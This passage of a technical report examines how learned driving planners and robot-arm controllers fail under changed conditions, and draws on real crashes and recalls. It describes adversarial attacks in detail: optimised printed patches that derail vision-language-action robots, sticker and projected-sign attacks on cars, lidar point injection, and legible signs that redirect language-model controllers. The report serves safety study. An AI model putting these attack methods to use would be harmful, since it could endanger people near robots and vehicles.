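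Another experiment turned the car slightly towards the opposite lane while traffic was approaching. At an angle of about 10 to 15 degrees, the planner's target speed jumped to normal driving speed. In the training data, the expert pulled out to overtake only when the road was clear, so a turned car always coincided with a clear road. During a drive, errors could compound, because a small steering mistake could make the planner accelerate into oncoming traffic.

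After a collision, the planner often kept accelerating and hit something else. The planner's training data contained only successful drives, so it included no examples of what to do after a crash.

The researchers also trained a version without any data from the simulated town used for testing. It scored 13.4, compared with 28.6 for the version trained with that data and about 62 for the expert program. Leaving out the town also removed almost 40% of the training data and much of its variety, so the new streets may not explain the whole drop. In the roadworks and overtaking experiments, the researchers altered a scene and recorded the planned path or speed, but the crashes and scores come from complete simulated drives, in which errors could compound. Some of the shortcuts may be specific to CARLA, where all roadworks look alike.

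### Robots on tasks they seemed to have mastered

Vision-language-action models (VLAs), the type of robot controller in the bit-flip experiments, often succeed in more than 90% of attempts on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are nearly the same as its training tasks, with objects shifted too little to see.

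Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one condition at a time for ten models. The table gives the success rates of four of them in percent:

| Model | Unchanged | Camera position | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
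| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Moving the camera and changing the robot's starting pose reduced performance the most. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, which is debatable for a camera that moves up to 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its original distance. But any real robot will encounter different starting poses. A camera on the wrist helps considerably, because its view of the gripper and the object hardly changes when the other camera moves or the light dims.

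Rewording the instruction had a relatively small effect, probably because the models made little use of it. When the researchers deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the models' success rate dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour in three models. One model, told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing, reached for a can of soup that stood in its place, and when nothing was there, it grasped at the air. It behaved nearly the same way when the instruction was random letters. With objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while the newer π0.5 had a 38% success rate on one group of tasks.

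Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models replay memorised movements, and the grasping at air supports this well. But part of the explanation may be simpler. The training tasks always contain the requested object, so the models, like a classifier with no "something else" category, have never had an example in which the right action was to do nothing.

Real conditions also change together. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes and found that the share of successes that remained was smaller than the product of the shares for each change alone. For example, if poor light alone left 90% of successes and a moved camera alone left 60%, independent effects would leave 54% under both, but the actual figure would be lower. Multiplying results from single changes therefore overestimates success under combined changes.

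*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 types of disturbance at three strengths, in 93,800 runs. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Covering part of the camera's view did the most harm, reducing a model's success rate to a third of normal on average.

Some of the disturbances in that study imitate malfunctions, such as missing joint readings and delayed or lost commands. Three of the seven models kept at most 7% of their normal success under the most severe loss of joint readings, while the other four performed about the same as the loss became more severe. Delayed commands hurt every model more than lost commands did. The same experiment can therefore measure how well a model tolerates both a failed sensor and an unfamiliar scene.

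When an instruction included distracting content, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 0.4% of its normal level, but Fei and colleagues, who also added irrelevant remarks to some instructions, had earlier found only a moderate loss. The results may differ because competing content confuses the model more than irrelevant remarks do, or because the software connecting the model to the simulator was different. A single figure for "robustness to language" depends heavily on how the tester words the instructions.

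### When a failed task is also a danger

LIBERO's success check records only whether the robot reached its goal. An arm fails the task whether it stops because it can't find the cup, drops the cup, or would have struck a person beside the table. Suppose one robot fails in 40% of attempts, always by stopping, while another fails in 20% and swings its arm across the workspace in a quarter of those failures. The second robot scores higher even though it makes a dangerous movement in 5% of attempts.

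For safety, the grasping at air is more worrying than the low success rates, because a robot that reaches for a remembered position will do so even if somebody's hand is there.

Driving tests count collisions, but their overall scores can reward dangerous behaviour. Gerstenecker and colleagues note that accelerating after a crash sometimes improves the CARLA score, because the car may get free and complete its route. Accuracy can also improve much more than safety. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) lets a planner keep adjusting itself to the images it receives. In artificial fog, this recovered on average 57.6% of the planned path's lost accuracy, but reversed only 23.3% of the increase in the collision rate.

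As with fault injection, calculating a failure rate from a benchmark result requires estimates from another source of how often robots meet a displaced cup or a covered camera, how often the resulting failure is a dangerous movement, and how often a person is within reach. Chen and colleagues weight their 22 disturbances equally, which is reasonable for comparing models but doesn't reflect how often each disturbance occurs in a factory.

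### What more varied training data achieves

Training on more varied data helps, mostly with the conditions that vary in the data. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional simulated runs with changed conditions. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same software generated the training runs and the test conditions, so even the large gain is little evidence of how the model would handle changes that nobody thought to simulate.

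Changing a model's design can sometimes help where the extra data did not. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses its movements relative to what it currently observes instead of in fixed room coordinates. It succeeds in 66.0% of attempts with a changed starting pose, compared with 46.2% for the best original model in the finished benchmark. Other improvements are narrower. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports large gains under visual changes but continued failures involving language and the robot's starting state.

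For driving, Wang and colleagues compared two ways to reduce the loss. Training the planners on five of the artificial appearances reduced the loss on the other five from 10.1% to 3.8% for LTF and from 7.9% to 5.3% for DiffusionDrive. They also replaced the planners' image-processing networks with DINOv3, a vision model trained on a very large collection of images, and kept its weights fixed. This reduced the loss to 1% or less for all three planners. DINOv3 was probably trained on many pictures of snow and sunsets, so these conditions may have been new only to the planner.

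The large vision model, DINOv3, is not clearly safer in ordinary conditions. On the original images, GTRS-Dense lost 1.5 points for collisions when it used DINOv3 and 1.0 when it did not. The test had about 1,400 scenes, so the difference corresponds to about seven scenes and could be chance. If the difference is real, unfamiliar appearances would have to make up nearly half of all driving before using DINOv3 reduced collisions overall.

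Further training can also undo the benefit. When Wang and colleagues let the planner's training adjust a smaller version of DINOv3, the score on the standard test rose from 86.4 to 86.8, but the drop in score when appearances changed grew from 2.2% to 7.5%. A developer who chose between the two versions by the standard test would pick the one that is more sensitive to changes in appearance.

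## Experiments that deceive the sensors or the model

Fog and misplaced cones mislead a learned controller by accident. To study deliberate deception, researchers search for the change that misleads the controller most, then test that change on signs, cars and robot arms. Some of these attacks make a robot fail at almost every task, while others stop working on a different model.

### Why a computed pattern works where random noise does not

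An attacker can use much the same calculation as training, but to increase the network's error, by leaving the weights alone and adjusting part of the image. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the problem for a printed patch in a robot's view roughly as follows:

best pattern = the p that maximises E[ J(x with p placed by t) ], subject to area(p) < ρ

Here x is a camera image from the robot's tasks, t is a random position, rotation and skew of the patch, J measures the model's error, E is the average over images and placements, and ρ is the largest permitted area. Without the limit on area, the attacker could cover the whole view. In most of these tests, the patch takes up 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or about 5%. The attacker averages over images and placements because a printed pattern looks different from every angle, and a pattern computed for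 a single image may fail when the camera moves. Researchers often vary brightness and contrast as well.

A simplified detector shows why the search matters. Suppose the difference d between its scores for "person" and "background" is a weighted sum of the pixel values. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels in three colours has 7,500 values, and suppose changing any one of them by the permitted amount moves d up or down by 0.001. Random changes mostly cancel out, and together they typically move d by 0.001 × √7,500, or about 0.09. An attacker who knows which way each value moves d can make every change lower it, for a total drop of 7.5. If d starts at 2, the detector's confidence in "person" stays near 88% under random changes but falls to 0.4% under the attacker's changes.

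Many real networks respond to small changes approximately as a weighted sum would, and the attacker can recalculate the best direction after every step. For a similar reason, the selected bit flips in the fault-injection experiments did more harm than random ones.

Lu and colleagues compared random and optimised patches on OpenVLA, a publicly available vision-language-action model. In simulation, the model completed 76.5% of its tasks without a patch, 71.7% with a patch of random noise, and 0.5% with a patch optimised on a version of the same model.

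### Signs, projected images, laser pulses and written text

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known early demonstration. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. A computed pattern can therefore still deceive a classifier after it is printed and seen from different distances and angles. But the classifier received images cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in the whole scene.

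Later attacks targeted the detectors that find signs. A *hiding attack* keeps the detector from finding a real sign, and an *appearing attack* makes it report a sign that is not there.

Some appearing attacks need no computed pattern. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, projected ordinary pictures of people and signs, and also inserted signs into billboard advertisements for a fraction of a second. Driver-assistance systems from Tesla and Mobileye treated them as real. The systems' mistake was to accept a flat picture as an actual traffic sign or person. In a sense, the detector correctly identifies what the picture shows, so making it more resistant to small changes in pixels would not help.

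Lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to come back, about 67 nanoseconds for an object 10 metres away. A device that sends its own pulses at the right moments can create points where there is no object. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that injecting points blindly was not enough to make the learned detector in Baidu's Apollo system report an obstacle. When they optimised the points, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, distinguish attacks on sensors from attacks on the algorithms that interpret the data, but the attack on Apollo had to deceive both the lidar and the detector.

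A controller built on a language model can also be misled by written text in its camera images. Suppose a delivery robot has been instructed to take a parcel to the third floor and passes a notice telling robots to leave all parcels by the door. The model processes the instruction and the notice together, and nothing guarantees that it will give priority to its owner's instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues (2025) searched for wordings of signs that redirect such controllers, and tested them on drone and driving tasks and on a small real vehicle. The attacker doesn't need an invisible pattern, since these signs use legible text.

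This danger probably varies widely between models. The robot arms that carried out their usual task even when instructed with random letters would presumably ignore a written notice too. A model that follows language better is more useful, but whoever writes the notice has more influence over it.

### From a fooled image to a crash

One wrong detection seldom changes how a vehicle moves. Most driving systems pass detections to a *tracker*, which links them from image to image. The tracker usually accepts a new object only after several detections, and keeps a known object for a short time if the detector loses it. An attack that works only in scattered images may therefore have no effect on the vehicle. A printed pattern is more likely to affect the tracker than a brief hardware fault is, because the pattern is still in view when the next image arrives.

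The system may then combine the camera's results with those from lidar and radar. Suppose a car brakes when either the camera or the lidar reports an obstacle. An attacker can fake an obstacle by fooling one sensor but has to fool both to hide a real one. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the attacker can hide one by fooling a single sensor but has to fool both to fake one. Real systems weigh the reports more finely, but their makers still have to balance the risk of missing real obstacles against the risk of braking for false ones. Lidar also does little to help the system tell signs apart, since a stop sign and a speed limit sign are both flat plates on a post.

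Different sensors can also share a weakness. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) computed shapes for objects such as traffic cones that fooled camera and lidar detectors at the same time. A simulated car running the Apollo driving software drove into one of these objects.

Finally, the wrong result has to change the planner's decision. A car that misses a stop sign may still stop for crossing traffic, and a driver who is paying attention may brake anyway. Researchers have to test an attack on a complete system to find out how far along this path it gets.

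### Hiding signs from four commercial cars

Before the study by Wang and colleagues, only two of the main published attacks on sign recognition using patches or posters had been tried on a commercial car, each on a single model. They tested four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To protect the makers, they do not say which car they left out or which result belongs to which car.

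One car could recognise only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers recreated three published hiding attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and computed the patterns on two publicly available detectors, because the cars' own software is secret. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times on a rooftop car park in sunshine, starting about 50 metres from the sign and driving at 5 mph. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign before the car passed it. The cars display a speed limit only as they pass the sign, so an attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the limit did not appear then.

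| Function attacked | Combinations | Always succeeded | Never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Car 2, speed limit | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | 6 | 0 | 6 |

All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The attacks had an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the same attacks were transferred between academic models in the original papers. FTE had the highest success rate in those papers, 89.8%, and had worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, yet one version of it prevented Car 2 from detecting the stop sign every time. Results on academic models evidently predicted poorly which attack would work on which car.

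Each combination had only three runs, so the individual results are uncertain. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as low as 37% after three successes and as high as 63% after three failures. The evidence that most attacks failed comes from all the runs taken together. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted all sales of five brands and tested at most one model from each.

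#### Cars that remember a sign

The researchers suspected that the cars kept signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there, even after a minute, whereas ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for no more than about three seconds. Car 1 did not keep the stop sign in memory.

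Memory makes a sign harder to hide and easier to invent. Suppose a car has m separate chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each with probability x. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time. To invent one, it has to succeed only once:

P(hide) = x^m
P(invent) = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With five chances, the results are:

| Success at each chance | Sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
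|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59% | more than 99.9% |
| 99% | 95% | more than 99.9% |

The gap is widest, at 93.8 percentage points, for an attack that works half the time.

Wang and colleagues then applied a version of this formula to measurements on academic detectors at distances up to 30 metres. When the attacker knew the detector completely, RP2 hid the stop sign in 56.8% of images on average, but the calculated chance of hiding it for the whole approach was 6.6%. For SIB, the same two figures were 87.1% and 45.1%. An appearing attack from the same work as SIB reached 87.6% by the corresponding calculation. When the attacker did not know the detector, the figures were 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making one appear.

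The cars faced only hiding attacks, so the large difference between hiding and inventing was calculated. Memory also does not explain all the car park results. Car 1 resisted all six attacks even though it had no memory for stop signs, and the only two successful attacks were against a function that does remember them. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones probably matter at least as much as memory.

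The formula also treats the chances as independent, but successive images of the same sign are not independent. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so an attack with an independent 90% chance of success in each second would hide the sign for the whole approach about one time in ten. Two attacks did so in all three runs, which suggests that success at one moment was strongly linked to success at the next. The formula may therefore overstate how hard it is to hide a sign. The slow speed probably helped the cars too, because at 30 mph they would have had less than four seconds to recognise the sign.

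The definition of success also somewhat understates the danger for a car that brakes by itself, because an attack counts as a failure if the system displays the sign before the car passes it. RP2 hid the sign in nearly every image taken from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop even under hard braking, so if it first recognised the sign at 8 metres, it would run through the junction.

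A symbol missing from the display is not yet a driving error, and a driver can still see a stop sign with stickers on it. For a car that reacts automatically, a fake sign may be a more serious problem than a hidden one, because the car could brake on an open road. If a car keeps a real sign in memory for a minute after detecting it for one second, as in the memory test, a projected sign that the car recognizes as a sign might also affect it long after the projector is off. Wang and colleagues reported the successful attacks to the maker of Car 2.

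### Printed patches in front of robot arms

Attacks on vision-language-action models have succeeded more consistently than the attacks on cars, usually because the researchers started with more knowledge of the model. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report the best-documented test on a real arm in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They printed a patch 18 centimetres square and mounted it in the workspace, facing the camera. OpenVLA controlled the arm and attempted each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

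| Task | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle of salad dressing into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

These differences are much too large to be chance. But even without the patch, the arm failed 28% of attempts at the first task and 42% at the second. Under attack, it failed 88% and 92%, and about a third of the failures on the first task and nearly half on the second would probably have happened anyway. The fairest measure of the damage is the relative drop in the success rate, which was 83% for the first task and 86% for the second.

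A more reliable robot would not necessarily resist such attacks better. In simulation, Lu and colleagues tested a later version of OpenVLA that completed 98.25% of its tasks. A patch computed on the original OpenVLA reduced this to 5.75% over 400 attempts. They also tried three tasks on a real robot, three times each with the patch, and all nine attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, this implies with 95% confidence that the failure rate is above about 70%. Lu and colleagues show the robot completing the tasks without the patch but do not report how often it did so. They also label some simulated results "physical" because they computed the patches on a model trained with recordings of real robots. With those weaker patches, the later OpenVLA completed 40.25% of its tasks.

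Most of these patches look like coloured noise, so a worker might well remove one. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, use an image generator to keep the patch looking like an ordinary picture while they optimise it. They also choose what the patch should make the robot do, such as freeze or move forward. In a test on a real robot arm that was putting bread in a basket, the arm stopped when the patch came into view, continued when the researchers removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the behaviour, although the main paper doesn't give the number of trials.

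In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) place a simulated patch, 25 centimetres square, under an object the robot has to handle. They computed the patch using FastWAM, a *world action model*, which also learns to predict how a scene will change. They then tested it on FastWAM and four other models, with 400 attempts per model and condition. The success rate of π0, a VLA whose design differs greatly from OpenVLA's, fell from 93% to about 24%.

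The attacker can also choose which part of a task to disrupt. In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues shifted the patch from the first object to the second. Across the five models, only 10 of 300 attempts then succeeded. In 87% of the failures, the robot had handled the first object correctly. They report that printed copies of the patch also disrupted a real robot.

#### How much of the harm comes from having a patch at all

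Unfamiliar objects can disrupt these models without any deception, so three of the studies include an unoptimised patch. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Study and model | No patch | Unoptimised patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, OpenVLA | 76.5% | 71.7% | 0.5% |
| Han and colleagues, OpenVLA | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% |
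| Liu and colleagues, LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% |
| Liu and colleagues, π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% |

More than half of the loss on FastWAM also occurred with the random patch, compared with only about an eighth on LaWAM, another world action model. Comparing an optimised patch only with no patch therefore attributes to the attacker some failures that an ordinary object, such as a brightly printed place mat, could also cause. In the terms of the car standards, those failures come from a functional insufficiency, and only the rest depend on deception.

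The position of the patch also matters. With the same optimised patch elsewhere on the table, π0 succeeded in 50% to 77% of attempts, depending on the spot. This may help to explain why the studies disagree. Lu and colleagues kept their patch clear of the objects, and π0's success rate fell only from 92% to 86%. When Liu and colleagues adapted the same method to FastWAM and put the patch under an object, π0's success rate fell to 49%. They changed both the model used to compute the patch and its position, so the results do not show how much each contributed. But a finding that a patch "does not transfer" to another model applies only to the positions tested.

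### What the attacker has to know

These results would matter less if every attack required a copy of the maker's secret software. The studies differ considerably on this point:

| Attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Patch by Wang and colleagues on a real arm | Internal information from the robot's own model, and the first images of the task |
| Transferred patch by Lu and colleagues | Full access to a related model |
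| Natural-looking patch by Han and colleagues, without inside access | About 200,000 requests to the robot's model, and the movements it returns |
| Patch under an object by Liu and colleagues | Full access to a different model, and a simulator for the tasks |
| Hiding attacks on the four cars | Publicly available detectors |

Anyone can download OpenVLA, so attackers can examine the inside of the model. If a manufacturer adapts a public model to its own robot, attackers can develop and test their attacks on the public version. Lu and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one model's internal image features from those of a related model. A pattern that disturbs the public model's features is therefore likely to disturb those of the adapted model.

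The number of requests that Han and colleagues' method needs is a bigger practical obstacle. At one per second, 200,000 requests would take more than two days, and a maker that offers its model over a network could notice them. An attacker who owns the same robot would not have this problem. Making fewer requests weakens the attack. In one comparison, the failure rate was 49% with a sixteenth of the usual number of requests and 100% with all of them.

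The attack by Wang and colleagues appears harder to carry out outside the simulator. It requires 10 to 40 images from the start of a task, then about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor to compute the patch. In the simulator, the patch can appear in the next image. A real attacker also has to print the patch and put it in place, and the robot may have finished by then. The attack is therefore most plausible against a robot that repeats the same job, as many factory robots do.

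All the printed attacks require someone to put an object where the camera can see it. This is easy beside a public road and harder in a locked factory, although a picture on a parcel or a mug could get in without a break-in. Some attacks require no knowledge of the model. For example, people have stopped robotaxis by placing traffic cones on them.

### When a fooled robot is dangerous

All four robot studies mainly count failed tasks, as do the experiments with changed operating conditions. A failed task can mean anything from an arm that stops to one that hits somebody.

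Han and colleagues come closest to separating these outcomes, because they choose the movement in advance and measure how consistently the robot carries it out. Freezing is often close to a safe state for an arm on a table, but not for a robot that is holding something heavy above a person or has to keep its balance. An attack that makes an arm move forward on command is more worrying, since the attacker could wait until somebody is in front of it.

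Wang and colleagues also measured the direction of movement in one group of simulated tasks. In the first image after the patch appeared, most commanded movements differed from the normal ones by 30 to 60 degrees. The arm then tended to overshoot and swing back and forth. These measurements are more informative about possible injuries than the success rate is, but the harm would depend on the arm's speed, force and distance from people.

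Lu and colleagues note that real robots smooth their movements and can partly compensate for a disturbed decision. This may prevent a sudden jerk, but it gives little protection when the patch stays in view and the model keeps outputting the wrong movement. A separate limit on speed and force would still apply, because it does not depend on the camera or the model.

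## Road accidents, recalls and fleet records

Investigators of a road accident have to work backwards from the wreck, the witnesses and whatever data the vehicle stored, unlike researchers in an experiment, who know what they changed. Investigators have often found it easier to explain a failure in a system that worked as designed than to prove a malfunction, because an automated car usually logs what it detected and planned, whereas a flipped bit disappears when the computer restarts.

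### Toyota's unintended acceleration

From 2009 to 2011, Toyota recalled millions of cars because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat. These mechanical defects did not explain every report of sudden acceleration, and many people suspected the electronics. In these cars, sensors measure the pedal's position and a computer opens the throttle to match, so a fault in either might open the throttle without a command from the driver.

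NHTSA asked NASA to look for such a fault. NASA's engineers examined the circuits, exposed cars to electromagnetic interference and analysed more than 280,000 lines of code. In one faulty pedal sensor they found a tin whisker, a hair-thin growth of metal that had caused a short circuit. Two faults in the sensor could together imitate a pressed pedal, but only within a narrow range of electrical resistance, and the warranty records did not show the pattern of repairs such faults should have left. NASA therefore identified no electronic cause of dangerous acceleration in its 2011 report, but added that the lack of proof did not make one impossible. NHTSA concluded that the trapped and sticking pedals were the only known defects, and that many of the other drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

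Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer, reached a different conclusion. In 2013 he testified for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case about a 2005 Camry that had crashed in 2007, injuring the driver and killing her passenger. Barr described a program task that set the throttle angle and also ran many of the safety checks. It was called "Task X" in court because its real name was confidential. One flipped bit in memory could stop this task while the throttle was open. The watchdog timer would not detect this, because another part of the program kept resetting it. NASA had understood from Toyota that the main processor's memory had error correction, but Barr testified that it did not. When engineers deliberately stopped the task in a running Camry, the throttle stayed open. If the driver was already braking when the task stopped, a remaining check reacted only after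 the driver released the brake.

These findings are largely compatible. NASA looked for a fault that would explain the reports and did not find one, while Barr showed that the car would respond dangerously to a fault if it occurred. Like the fault-injection experiments on driving computers, his evidence doesn't establish how often the fault occurs. No one could show that the bit had flipped in Bookout's car. The jury needed only to find that a software failure was more likely than not, and it awarded $3 million in damages. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Barr's testimony is strong evidence that the safety mechanisms had gaps, but much weaker evidence of how many accidents those gaps caused.

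### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags across a dark road, away from any crossing. The detector in this report's running example misses such a person, but Uber's car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 110 metres away. At 44 mph, it could have stopped in less than 30 metres by braking hard.

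The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, reconstructed what happened from the car's logs. Its 2019 report gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Expected movement or planned response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
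| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path, so the system recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
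| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car starts to slow gently and sounds a warning |

Each time the system reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It therefore kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers had deliberately included the final one-second delay because they worried about false alarms. When the system recognised an emergency, it held back braking while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to react. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 17 mph, provided the brakes responded at once.

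Volvo built the car with its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched that system off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking system active. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The investigators found no fault messages, and the automated system was operating as designed. The crash is a clear case of functional insufficiency because the specification had a gap (it did not cover people crossing outside crosswalks) and the system's performance was limited (its classification of the pedestrian was unstable). But the NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, so sorting accidents by official probable cause would put this one under human error. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision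 of operators among the contributing factors.

### The Cruise dragging

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her. It stopped, then drove towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, analysed the logs and found that the taxi had registered a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact but to stay where it was after a frontal one. A camera had the woman's legs in view, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

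According to Exponent, the taxi ended the manoeuvre early because one wheel was turning against the woman's body. The software classified the unusual wheel speeds as a vehicle fault and stopped the car. No part had malfunctioned, but a check written for malfunctions ended the dragging because this particular mistake happened to disturb the wheels.

Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a safe state, but here it depended on identifying where the car had been hit and whether anybody was under it. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. A practical road test before launch would probably not have revealed the problem.

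### Waymo and flooded roads

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has had several problems in which the software detected a danger, or at least sent a query about it, and the car drove on anyway. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued. The recall covered all 3,791 driverless systems in the fleet.

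No part had failed, and a better water detector alone would not have helped. The weakness was that the car responded to possibly impassable water by slowing down. That is reasonable for a puddle, but entering deep water can make a car uncontrollable at any speed.

Waymo's interim remedy, applied the same day, did not change this step. The company changed its weather rules and maps so that cars would avoid places and times with a high risk of floods on faster roads, which narrowed what the standards call the operational design domain (ODD). This is quick and needs no retraining, but it works only if somebody can predict where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The April limits evidently had not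 solved the problem. When Waymo filed the recall report on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy.

### Waymo and school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA says the car came out of a side street, passed close to children who were getting off, and turned across the front of the bus. The regulator opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations that autumn and asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children were travelling to and from school. A district spokesman told CBS News that the company refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around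 stopped school buses*, 2025).

Waymo traced the problem to an interaction between an existing rule against obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses, and a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predict what others will do. After the release, a car waiting behind or opposite a stopped bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) stresses that the sensors remained fully functional and that no collision occurred. The company links 12 traffic citations to this behaviour.

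The old rule had not caused this problem until the new prediction method changed its inputs. If Waymo's account is right, the rule and the predictor could each have passed their own tests, even though cars using both drove past buses. Engineers installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, who said the cars now did better than human drivers "in this important area".

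Austin reported another citation on 1 December, and on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car passed a bus that was picking up pupils. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on the bus's cameras. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

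Here the car stopped correctly, recognised that it might be facing a school bus, and asked for help, but a human assistant gave it the wrong information. That mistake could explain the event without a fault in the car or the interaction described in the recall, though the NTSB has not yet determined the cause or explained why the assistant answered that way. The design can still be criticised for letting one mistaken "No" release a car that is already standing safely. The car could, for example, wait for a second opinion whenever its own cameras appear to show flashing lights.

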